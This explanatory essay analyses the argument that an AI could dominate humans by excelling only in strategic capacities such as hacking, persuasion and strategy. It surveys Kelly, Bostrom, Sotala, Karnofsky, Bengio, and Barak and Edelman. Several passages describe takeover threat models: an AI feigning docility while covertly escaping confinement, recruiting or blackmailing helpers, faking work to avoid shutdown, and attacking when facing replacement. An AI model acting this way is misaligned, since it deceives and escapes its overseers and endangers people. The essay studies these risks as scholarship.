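# The argument that AI could dominate humans without being better at everything

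## Kelly's argument and three replies to it

Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence concerns superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The fear is that people could not control such a system, and that one with the wrong goals might take power from them or kill them. Some skeptics argue that superintelligence will never exist, because intelligence consists of many separate abilities and no machine will lead in all of them. One reply accepts nearly all of this but denies that it makes anyone safer. On this view, an AI would need to surpass humans only in the abilities that decide who holds power, such as strategy, manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production, and could be hopeless at everything else.

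Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, put the skeptical case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay that he posted on his site The Technium in April 2017. He thinks the usual story of an AI takeover rests on five assumptions without evidence, and he sets a claim of his own against each:

1. Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing.
2. Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either.
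3. Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in any other material.
4. No dimension of intelligence goes on without limit.
5. Intelligence is only one of the things that progress depends on.

Kelly's points about trade-offs between abilities, and about how little thinking achieves without experiments, matter for how much an AI could do with its advantages. But the claim about dimensions would end the discussion if it were true, and most of the replies address it.

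### No ladder of minds

Kelly argues against treating intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that is low in small animals, high in geniuses, and will one day be higher in a machine than in any human. He thinks biology has already rejected a similar ranking of species. Every species alive today has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so a cockroach is as evolved as a person, and an accurate chart would place all species on the rim of a disk. He says the same of minds. Nobody has a measurement that would rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale by intelligence. Zoologists measure many kinds of cognition, and animals outperform people on some of them. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns.

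Machines already beat people at some tasks, such as arithmetic (a calculator) and storing web pages (a search engine). Kelly expects them to do so at many more, but he writes that "no one entity will do all we do better." He compares this to physical ability, where after 200 years of industry machines as a class outrun and outlift any human, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

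Kelly draws two conclusions from the premise that intelligence has many dimensions. The first is that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and the second is that an AI takeover is a myth, closer to religion than to science. Kelly's other four claims are meant to support the second conclusion. A reader can accept the premise and reject both conclusions. The conclusions are also hard to reconcile, since the forecast that no machine will do everything better than humans makes sense only if someone can say, for each ability, which of two minds is better.

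Kelly's position is less absolute than his title. Near the end he admits that he could be wrong, that someone might find a universal metric for intelligence, and that the probability of some kind of AI singularity is "greater than zero," though he thinks it very unlikely. He also supports work on friendly AI. He compares the danger to that of an asteroid strike, which he thinks deserves some preparation but should not govern policy on everything else.

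The premise itself has held up well. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and calls it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. To measure that on one scale, the paper argues, a researcher would have to list the kinds of cognitive task, weight them, test a system on each and combine the results. Another researcher could choose a different list and different weights, about as plausible, and get a very different number, and no fact would settle which of them was right. Using humans as the standard doesn't help much, because people keep changing the standard (chess counted as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it) and it favors whatever humans happen to be good at.

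They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is superhuman in some domains, subhuman in others, and liable even in its strong domains to mistakes that few humans would make. They think this is much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task, a view close to Kelly's own forecast, but they do not find it reassuring. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and no one concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. They argue that a bizarre failure does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as a high IQ score does not show that it has any. They also cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people may miss the arrival of superintelligence if they wait for an AI that acts just like a human as the sign that it is near.

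### Felten's center fielder

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied soon after Kelly's essay appeared, in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He takes no side on whether human intelligence has one dimension or many, and he calls the question open for machines. But he rejects Kelly's inference that if intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is meaningless. His example is playing center field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, so each is a better center fielder than he is, regardless of how running is weighted against throwing.

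Superiority in every dimension is what economists call Pareto dominance. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the scores of two minds, A and B, on dimension *i*, then A is superior to B in every dimension when *a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ for every *i*, and *a*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ for at least one. The definition contains no weights, so the problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise about weighting does not apply to it, but it leaves most pairs of minds unranked. One reader objected under Felten's post that nobody has a list of the component skills of intelligence, as everyone does for a center fielder. That's fair, but the lack of a list makes superiority in every dimension hard to verify, which is a smaller problem than having no meaning.

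I would be wrong to read more into the example than Felten does.

 

Felten shows that such an entity is conceivable, but Kelly forecast that nobody will build one. Felten himself expected machines to pass humans gradually, in more and more dimensions, with a long period in which humans and machines are each better at some things. If the danger began only at the end of that period, Kelly's forecast would still be some comfort.

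### Russell's chimpanzee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the obvious answer to Kelly is that AI could surpass humans in all relevant dimensions, but that it would not need to in order to be dangerous. Chimpanzees, he writes, probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's standard humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because humans allow it. Scott Alexander, in a *Book Review* on his blog Slate Star Codex, says Kelly's argument is a case of "proving too much" because, if it worked, it would also rule out a difference between humans and chimpanzees that plainly exists.

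The trouble with the argument is its example, which rests mainly on Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007). Five numerals appeared at scattered points on a touchscreen, white squares covered them after 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and the subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. The shortest interval leaves no time for the eyes to explore the screen. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, got roughly 80% of trials right at every interval, while nine university students got worse as the interval shrank and finished far behind. But Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student, so the well-known result comes from one animal. The two chimpanzees had also already been trained on numerals and had ten test sessions each, while each student had one.

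Practice made a large difference. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, and both matched Ayumu. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) review the literature in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and cite another experiment in which trained humans reached 90% against Ayumu's 80%. They estimate chimpanzee working memory capacity at 2 ± 1 items, compared with 7 ± 2 for humans, and doubt that Ayumu's performance reflects working memory at all.

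The dispute is not fully settled. *The Chimp Challenge*, by Roberts and Quillinan, turned the task into an online game that about 170 people played. On five numerals, 66 of the better players came within 5% of Ayumu. But Matsuzawa has reported 80% accuracy from a chimpanzee on eight numerals, and the best human player on nine managed 18%, so Roberts and Quillinan still put the chimpanzees ahead. Their players had an easier version of the task, with no gaps in the number sequence, but most had little practice. A newer experiment does not support the example either, because *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) again compared trained chimpanzees with people who had no training in the task.

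So Russell's "probably" is too strong. His argument still works with a different example, though, because it needs only a species that beats humans in one dimension and still lives at their mercy. Kelly's own squirrel is one such species, and the bat, which interprets sonar better than any person, is another. Someone might object that sonar is perception and not intelligence, but Kelly can't easily do so, because he counts remembering acorns and storing web pages as intelligence.

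Russell's case has another weakness, which using a different animal does not fix. Humans lead chimpanzees, squirrels and bats in a great many dimensions, including most of those that matter for controlling other species. The case shows that the dominant party can trail in some dimensions, but it provides little evidence about how few it needs to lead in.

### Kaura's shorter list

The blogger Kaura takes up that question in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who had extended Kelly's case on his blog The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel had suggested using Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal definition of intelligence, which adds up an agent's performance across all possible problems and gives simpler problems more weight. Kaura would leave most of those problems out. Judging danger, on this view, requires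 counting only the problems that bear on predicting and influencing the actual world, and comparing the AI's performance with that of humans as a collective.

Kaura bases this weighting on a specific interest, which is who gets their way when humans and a machine want different things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain about arbitrary weighting, but they themselves say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Their complaint would apply if Kaura were trying to measure intelligence as such.

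Kaura concedes to Kelly that no mind can solve every problem, that nothing can be best at everything, and that humans may always do human-style thinking more efficiently than silicon does. But Kaura argues that an AI could still get far ahead in the dangerous dimensions, and that the list of problems easy for an AI and insurmountable for humans could become worrying while it is still short. Kaura also admits that nobody knows very well which skills belong on the list.

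Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, and an AI may remain inferior to humans in some of them.
2. Some dimensions are strategic capacities: abilities that help their holder gain or keep power over others who resist.
3. An AI could become superior to humans in the strategic capacities while remaining inferior elsewhere.
4. Superiority in the strategic capacities alone is enough for an AI to dominate humans.
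5. Therefore an AI could dominate humans without superiority in every dimension.

Kelly supplies the opening premise himself. The existence of strategic capacities is hard to deny, though their membership is another matter (Bostrom's list of "superpowers" is one attempt at it). Some invented scores out of ten show that the third premise is at least coherent:

- Humans: strategy 6, persuasion 6, hacking 5, manual dexterity 9, reading everyday scenes 9.
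- AI: strategy 8, persuasion 7, hacking 9, manual dexterity 3, reading everyday scenes 5.

Neither side is better in every dimension. Humans have the higher total score, 35 to 32, but the AI leads 50 to 45 if hacking is counted three times, which shows how arbitrary a single scale is. Under either count, the AI leads in strategy, persuasion and hacking, the three dimensions that the example treats as strategic. Kaura spends most of the post on whether anyone can build such a machine. He argues that human brains are limited because they are noisy, use a lot of energy and have slow axons, and because evolution shaped them more for reproduction and life in groups than for changing the world on a large scale. Designers can choose hardware and algorithms suited to large-scale change, so Kaura expects machines to get well past humans before they reach their own limits.

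The argument depends on its fourth premise, the sufficiency claim. Without it, the argument describes only a machine that is very good at some things and poor at others. In the example, the premise means that a 3 for dexterity will not stop the AI from winning. Kaura does not prove this. The post assumes that the AI has the material resources it needs, and leaves open whether excellent reasoning alone would be enough to threaten human existence.

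## Which capacities are strategic, and how one can yield another

Kaura does not settle which skills belong on the list of dangerous ones, but Bostrom had already proposed a list in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom also rejected a single scale of ability, writing that even an AI with an IQ of 6,455 might be just a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving test questions. So he lists six tasks that matter for gaining power, and says that a system has a "superpower" if it excels sufficiently at one of them.

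| Superpower | What the skill is | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI and researching other ways to improve thinking | A smarter system, which can then improve itself further |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities in pursuit of a distant goal | Success against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modeling people's psychology and persuading them | Human supporters, guards who let the AI out of confinement, influence over states and organizations |
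| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems | Stolen money and computing power, escape from confinement, control of infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology | Weapons, surveillance systems, the means to settle space |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Wealth, and with it influence, services and hardware |

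Bostrom describes these as "some" of the relevant tasks, so he allows that there may be others. None of the six skills requires a body. If the list is right, the AI in the invented scores could dominate humans despite its 3 for dexterity.

Bostrom's standard for a "superpower" is very high. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, he requires a system to substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. For strategizing, manipulation and hacking, he compares it with its opponents or targets, such as strategic rivals, the people it tries to influence, or computer security experts. He infers that only one agent can hold a given superpower at a time, which suggests that he means the combined standard for all six. Katja Grace interprets him that way in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a summary of the chapter for an online reading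 group. Bostrom notes that a narrow AI that earned its owners several billion dollars a year would fall far short of the economic superpower, because the rest of the world economy would still be about ten thousand times larger. By the same standard, a program that outperforms every individual hacker lacks the hacking superpower as long as the world's security teams can keep it out by working together and using their own software.

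The invented scores give the AI a 9 for hacking and humans a 5, but they don't specify whether the 5 is for one good professional or for all humans together. An AI that outscores one professional is easy to imagine, but it's doubtful that it could dominate anyone. An AI that outscores all humans together would be formidable, but also much harder to build. The argument fails if it compares the AI with one professional to show that it could become superior in the strategic capacities, and then with all humans together to show that this superiority would be enough.

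### Turning one capacity into others

Bostrom gives only limited support to the view that an AI could remain strong in some capacities and weak in others. He writes that a full superintelligence would have all six superpowers, and that it is "not clear" whether a system could have some of them and remain unable to acquire the rest for any significant period. He thinks that building a machine with even one of them is probably as hard as building general human-level AI. He can imagine exceptions, such as a very large collective of humanlike minds that might outproduce the world economy without being much good at strategy, or a specialized engineering AI that might design molecular machines and be useless at everything else. But he has doubts about the engineering AI, because it might need a wide range of abilities to interpret what its users want, predict how a design will behave in the real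 world, deal with bugs and procure materials.

The gaps may close because one capacity can yield another. Intelligence amplification does this most directly, since a system that is good enough at designing minds can give itself whatever it lacks, including empathy and political acumen. Other capacities need a detour. A strategist might maneuver itself into being the system that human researchers choose to improve. An AI that starts out with nothing but skill at hacking or trading could go by way of money:

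1. It steals funds, or earns them in markets or by selling work online.
2. It buys computing power and data, and it hires people. Engineers, lawyers and couriers have abilities that it lacks, so it can use those abilities before it has them.
3. It puts the hardware and the people to work on its own weak points, for instance on a better model of human psychology or a robot body.
4. The new abilities bring in more money and more helpers, and the cycle repeats.

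Bostrom mentions most of these moves, though not as one sequence. He also retells a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that relies heavily on outside help. An AI with superhuman skill in molecular design orders synthetic DNA from commercial laboratories, then pays, blackmails or fools one person into mixing the deliveries. The result is a primitive nanotechnology, which builds a better one. Bostrom points out that only the molecular design exceeds human ability, since a human thought up the plan and ordinary swindlers find gullible people online every day. He concludes that a superintelligence's "power resides in its brain, not its hands," and that one pliable accomplice would probably be enough to start. The chemistry is the weakest part of the scenario, and Bostrom acknowledges in a note that an AI's advantage in research may depend on access to laboratories wherever modeling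 can't replace experiments.

The route through money has weak points of its own. Money buys only what somebody is willing to sell, and hired people can quit or go to the police. Success also attracts attention. Under Grace's post, one reader worried about a trading AI that gathers trillions of dollars and spends them on developing more general AI. Another replied that the world would shut the stock markets before it let one trader dominate them like that, and would make people buy shares in person, on paper. The second reader probably overestimates how fast governments act, but is right that a fortune has value only if other people honor it. An AI would do better to stay inconspicuous, which means converting its wealth slowly.

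### A takeover with and without self-improvement

Bostrom puts the capacities to work in an illustrative takeover with four phases:

1. Pre-criticality: researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, at first with a lot of human help.
2. Recursive self-improvement: the AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, and each improvement makes it better at producing the next. It gains the intelligence amplification superpower and, through it, the other five.
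3. Covert preparation: the AI makes a plan and pretends to be docile. If its developers have confined it, it gets out by persuasion or hacking, and it gathers money, hardware and human helpers.
4. Overt implementation: now strong enough to drop the secrecy, the AI removes human opposition, perhaps with a weapon of its own design, or destroys the human habitat in the course of its construction projects.

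By the time this AI acts against anyone, it is far ahead of humans in all six capacities and probably in most other things, so the scenario illustrates the reply to Kelly poorly. A scenario without the second phase would illustrate it better. The reply's usual list of capacities is Bostrom's list without intelligence amplification.

People who think runaway self-improvement is a fantasy can still accept the argument if it leaves that capacity out. The AI can get its strategic capacities from its developers, who have commercial and military reasons to train for them, and it can hire help for the rest. But self-improvement is Bostrom's main reason for expecting one AI to gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. He thinks a single project will probably gain such an advantage if the rise from human level to superintelligence takes a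 few years or less. If it takes decades, he expects several projects to go through it in parallel. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, among them the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile, he puts the gap between the first country and the second at between one month and five years. An AI that improves at the pace of ordinary product development will probably have rivals at about its own level, some of them working for humans, so it would have to outperform people who have AI help.

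### A threshold without opponents

Another of Bostrom's ideas seems at first to strongly support the reply. He defines a singleton as a single coordinated decision-maker with no external rivals, and a wise one is patient and alert to the risk of extinction. A set of capabilities passes his "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" if a wise system with those capabilities and no intelligent opposition could colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe. Bostrom considers this threshold low, and in Grace's summary, some sets of skills would pass it despite being strong in only a few narrow areas.

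But the definition assumes there are no opponents, and the reply to Kelly is about who wins against opponents. Bostrom thinks present-day humanity passes the threshold, and he suggests that humans may have passed it 20,000 years ago, when they had stone axes and fire. If they did, passing it is very little evidence that an AI could defeat several billion people who want to stop it. The threshold better supports the narrower claim that a modest set of abilities can grow into almost any other, given patience and no interference. An AI that had to hide from the police and compete with other AIs would lack the time and freedom that the definition assumes.

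### Versions that ask for less

Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), a blog post about a then forthcoming book chapter, comes closest to stating the reply outright. Sotala argues that people worry about superintelligence because it is assumed to have the cognitive capabilities needed to take over the world, and that an AI with only those capabilities should worry them just as much, even if it was "dumb" by the usual standard. Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities, and answers critics who share Kelly's view that an AI would need to be superintelligent in "just the ones we care about."

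Sotala names three crucial capabilities (social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare) and expects that there are others. The level at which each becomes dangerous depends on the defenses it meets. The same skill at making biological weapons is a much greater threat to a world with poor biological defenses than to one with good ones. Sotala's chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, places the point at which crucial capabilities might emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. Its 2024 Polish translation, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, includes some ways an AI could turn one capability into another without money. A manipulative AI could find collaborators to act in fields where it is weak, and an AI that breaks into computers could obtain material for blackmail.

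Sotala also considers a less demanding outcome than world domination. An AI that destroyed humanity and itself in the same attack would cause a catastrophe, but it would not count as having had a decisive strategic advantage because it would never have dominated the world. Sotala therefore introduces the major strategic advantage, a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means at least ten million deaths. Gaining such an advantage may not require superhuman ability. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted hospitals, and the Soviet Union could once produce 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year. Sotala thinks the world has avoided the worst disasters because of the values of the people in key positions, not because such disasters are too difficult to cause.

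An AI might also attack long before it could expect to win outright. Sotala borrows a simple model from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which *P* is the AI's own estimate of its chance of success and *U* is the value that it expects from each outcome. A rational AI turns on humans when

*P* × *U*(success) + (1 − *P*) × *U*(failure) > *U*(cooperation).

If success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and continued cooperation 30, the AI attacks only when it thinks its chance of success is above 30%. If it learns that its developers are about to replace it, cooperation may be worth only 5, and a 6% chance is enough. Rival AIs can also lower the threshold, because an AI that waits may lose to a rival. A weak system with one crucial capability could therefore be more dangerous than a stronger one that has reason to wait.

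Sotala's position is therefore easier to defend than Bostrom's, but it proves less. Humans could lose ten million people and remain in charge, so an argument that ends in a major strategic advantage does not establish the sufficiency claim, which is about domination. Sotala does sketch one route from crucial capabilities to domination, in which Google follows the advice of a strategy AI, grows too powerful for society to stop, and uses code written by the AI to sabotage everyone else's AI projects without their noticing. The AI, officially still an adviser, contributes strategy and programming. The company already has the money, the staff and the legal right to operate, so the AI avoids most of the work a lone AI would have to do to convert its capabilities into those resources.

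Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, doesn't think that the AI needs to be superior in any dimension. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) he assumes an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person could do from a computer, and does it no better. His argument is about how many of them there would be. Using a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computation that went into the training could then run

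10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ copy-seconds, or about 300 million copy-years.

Its owner could run several hundred million copies for a year each, which is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. If the copies earned money and rented more hardware, their number could grow into the billions. The estimate depends on the accuracy of its two inputs (if each copy cost ten times as much to run, there would be a tenth as many), and Karnofsky presents it as a simplified example. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

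Karnofsky argues that AIs could avoid being switched off by recruiting human allies to rent property and machines for them, or by faking the work a company expected while they kept running on its servers. They could then make money, do research and build weapons, again using some capacities to gain others, but with a huge workforce from the start. He assumes that the AIs would coordinate with each other against humans, so he gives little weight to a balance of power between AIs with different owners.

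Karnofsky's argument avoids Bostrom's very high bar, but it is not quite the reply to Kelly, because it assumes AIs that match people at nearly everything that doesn't take a body, and Kelly doubts that anyone will build such a machine. If an AI had serious gaps, all 300 million copies would share them. But that many copies could turn a modest lead in hacking or research into something closer to superiority over civilization as a whole, so a defender of the reply can use Karnofsky's arithmetic without assuming that the AIs are good at everything.

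*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) has a much shorter list of capacities. It sorts expert opinion into three camps, one of which, the "dominance doctrine", combines just automated AI research and military technology. On this view, AI that does AI research turns a small lead into one that rivals can't close. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defenses, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and protection against nuclear missiles, until it can neutralize every opponent with little loss to itself. Amadori and colleagues describe this view without arguing for it, and add that a state that won the race might not remain stable at home.

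In this version a state or a company dominates, because the doctrine rests on the assumption that the winner keeps control of its AI. (Under the rival extinction doctrine, progress is expected at a similar pace, but nobody keeps control.) Human owners provide a government, an army and factories, so their AI has less need to manipulate people or earn its own money. Two capacities therefore seem closer to sufficient than they would be for an AI acting alone. But one of them is intelligence amplification, which is expected under the doctrine to lead to superintelligence, so this short list doesn't help anyone who wants to make the argument without self-improvement.

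## Whether superiority in these capacities is enough

The sufficiency claim is about a contest, so whether it holds depends on how each side's strengths and weaknesses combine. Suppose winning takes hacking, persuasion and physical production. The scores below are invented. Each measures a whole side's ability, so the opponents' 5 for hacking covers all their security experts together.

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Physical production |
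|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Opponents | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The AI wins 9 to 6 if the best capacity decides the contest, and 20 to 16 if the total does. But it loses 2 to 5 under a weakest-link rule, which assumes that success depends on a side's worst necessary capacity. If it pays or persuades enough people to raise its production from 2 to 6, it wins under that rule too, 6 to 5.

Each rule fits some situations. A thief who wants to empty one bank account needs only one excellent skill, but anyone who wants to rule a country for decades needs electricity and spare parts, and brilliant hacking won't make up for a stopped power station. Domination is closer to ruling a country, so the weakest-link rule is the fairer test of the sufficiency claim. Most objections to the claim are reasons to think the AI will keep a low score somewhere, or that its opponents won't stay at 5.

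### Trade-offs and the "no free lunch" principle

Kelly's essay on The Technium includes an engineer's maxim: "You cannot optimize every dimension." He compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably but none very well, and he expects specialized systems to beat such a mind at each job. Hoel, on The Intrinsic Perspective, turns the maxim into a "No Free Lunch principle". He argues that whatever adapts a brain or a neural network to one kind of problem handicaps it at another.

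The name comes from a set of theorems by David Wolpert and William Macready, which concern averages over all possible problems. For example, if each of three closed boxes either holds a coin or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher who may open two boxes will find at least one coin in exactly six of the eight, whichever two they pick, and even if the second choice depends on what was in the first box. Averaged over all eight arrangements, no method is better than any other. But if coins are more common in the left-hand box, a searcher who always opens that box will do better than one who never does.

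The theorems give every arrangement equal weight, and in larger problems nearly all arrangements are noise, with no pattern a mind could use, whereas the actual world is full of patterns. As a reader pointed out under Hoel's post, the theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Hoel doesn't really dispute this. He notes that the theorems don't account for how likely each problem is, and he rests his case on a looser principle, supported by analogies and examples. He writes that no organism could outdo every other species in that species' own habitat, since it would have to be hardier than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He also cites research by Julian Togelius in which no single program did well across a range of computer games.

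That evidence is dated, and in a later note on his 2017 post, Hoel accepts that single systems now do well at many tasks. He expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though still not superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his co-authors give a reason why generality has been easier to achieve than Hoel expected. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), says that learning systems benefit tremendously from exposure to many domains, because knowledge of one helps with reasoning about another. It adds that a specialized system can still beat a generalist in its own field. The benefit of broad learning weakens the objection, but it also makes the very lopsided AI described in the reply to Kelly less likely, since a system that is excellent at strategy and persuasion will probably be decent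 at a lot of other things.

Kaura argues in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that trade-offs favor the machine, since a designer can give up abilities that humans need only to survive and live in groups. Hoel himself lists seven things that no single mind could do together, including playing perfect Go, spotting two matching pixels on a screen, and planning world domination. An AI that could plan world domination would be no less dangerous if it gave up the other six.

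The trade-off objection would be stronger if strategic capacities traded off against each other, so that a better hacker had to be a worse persuader. Hoel offers no evidence of that, and Kaura points out that most cognitive abilities are positively correlated in humans. Even if machines did face such trade-offs, several specialized AIs could divide the work. Bengio and colleagues think a narrow AI without expertise in areas like persuasion and hacking couldn't escape human control by itself, but they warn narrow AIs with complementary skills might collude.

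Hoel also expects specialists to outcompete any generalist, which suggests that people could defend themselves against a general AI with specialized ones. Kaura answers that people wouldn't know which specialists to build against a plan they didn't understand, and that a sufficiently capable generalist would make better use of specialists than they could. Kaura's answer is convincing if the AI is already far ahead in strategy, but less so for defenses that people can build in advance without knowing anybody's plan, such as software with fewer security holes.

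### Experiments, brains and hands

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no amount of thought about the existing literature will reveal how cells age. Somebody has to do the experiments, which take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation is of limited help because a model runs faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, and researchers then have to check against reality whether the omission mattered. Kelly still thinks AI will speed up discovery considerably, partly by picking out the most promising experiments.

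He is right about this, but how much testing slows an AI depends on the capacity. It slows technology research most, because even a drug designed by an AI has to go through years of trials. It also slows intelligence amplification, since Kelly expects new kinds of minds to require plenty of trial and error. It slows hacking and persuasion much less. An attacker can try an exploit on a copy of the target software and know within seconds whether it works, and an AI that talks to millions of people gets quick feedback on what persuades them.

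The time that physical work takes can also put defenders at a disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues discuss an AI that secretly prepares and then releases a contagious, lethal virus. They argue that even with help from friendly superintelligences, people would need months or years to produce a vaccine, because clinical trials and manufacturing might take far longer than finding a candidate. The attacker would have finished its slow work before anyone was trying to stop it. The thinkism objection is therefore stronger against sudden technological miracles than against an AI that takes its time to prepare.

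Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, doubts the link between intelligence and power for a different reason. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to stand to humans as a human does to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't dominate the world.

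One explanation in the discussion under Grace's post is that humans owe their power to cultural transmission. Once people could store knowledge and pass it on, each generation could start where the last had stopped. One participant said that the capabilities of humans 20,000 years ago were more like a chimpanzee's than like those of a modern person with the internet. Another objected that Stone Age people had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did.

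If culture was the missing ingredient, brain growth brought little power for millions of years because another necessary capacity was close to zero, as the weakest-link rule would predict. Davis's point would then be a good objection to the view that power rises smoothly with intelligence, but it would apply less strongly to an AI trained on the written record. Such an AI starts with the culture that earlier large-brained animals lacked, although it does not have hands.

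Bengio and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, a rogue AI would have to rely on humans for physical work and on human industry for its energy and hardware. They argue that it could get this help through persuasion. In a strict hierarchy, it would only need to influence the leaders, who direct everyone below them, so it might offer a dictator technological or political advantages in return for help. They also point out that the head of an organization can already do the whole job remotely.

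They recognize that this route is risky for the AI, because some people are hard to persuade and each failed attempt may reveal part of the plan. An AI could lower the risk by building trust first, or by merely nudging someone already hesitating between two options. In the worked example, though, the AI's production score of 6 consists mostly of other people's labor, and it falls back toward 2 if those people find out what they are working for and quit. The AI therefore has to keep deceiving its helpers, or keep them loyal, until it has machines that can replace them, which is a much longer task than persuading one accomplice to mix some chemicals.

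### Long plans, and humans with AI tools

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman question whether even a very large lead in strategy would be worth much. In their 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, they accept for the sake of argument that AI will far surpass today's humans in many fields and that some systems will pursue long-term goals. They argue that the work of an engineer or programmer, such as a design for a bridge, can be tested on its own merits, but nobody can judge the strategy of a head of government or chief executive with confidence until it has played out.

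Intelligence helps a lot in the first kind of work, they argue, but less and less in the second as the horizon lengthens. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated forecast easily beats a simple rule for the next few days, but its advantage shrinks further ahead until neither does better than the seasonal average. They expect a similar pattern in politics and business, which involve many people who are hard to predict. A plan that depends on a long series of moves and countermoves works in chess, where the rules never change, but tends to fail elsewhere.

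The two also discuss Bostrom's superpowers. They say that hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the work of engineers and scientists, and that societies don't choose their leaders for those skills. If AI improves mainly through more hardware, intelligence amplification becomes largely a matter of acquiring resources. On social manipulation, they think an advantage in intelligence can achieve little, and give the examples of trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. Bengio and colleagues instead illustrate superhuman persuasion with an adult who talks a child into something harmful. Adults often fail to get a particular object away from a particular child, but they can easily find some child who will go along with them, and an AI that needs helpers can choose whom to approach.

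Barak and Edelman's evidence about leaders is weak. They cite army test scores of Swedish men, in which doctors were about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. They argue that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. But chief executives also need experience, contacts and abilities that the test doesn't measure, and boards choose them imperfectly. The scores also provide no evidence about a mind outside the human range. On the forum LessWrong, Edelman, posting as benedelman, agreed that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article."

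They have another reason to doubt that training will produce great strategists. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a long sequence of actions, and each action may lead to a dead end, its chance of getting any useful signal falls exponentially with the length of the sequence. With a 1% risk at each step, a system gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. This obstacle has proved easier to get around than it looked in 2022, since AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Those tasks are still far shorter than the strategies of companies and governments, which take years to carry out.

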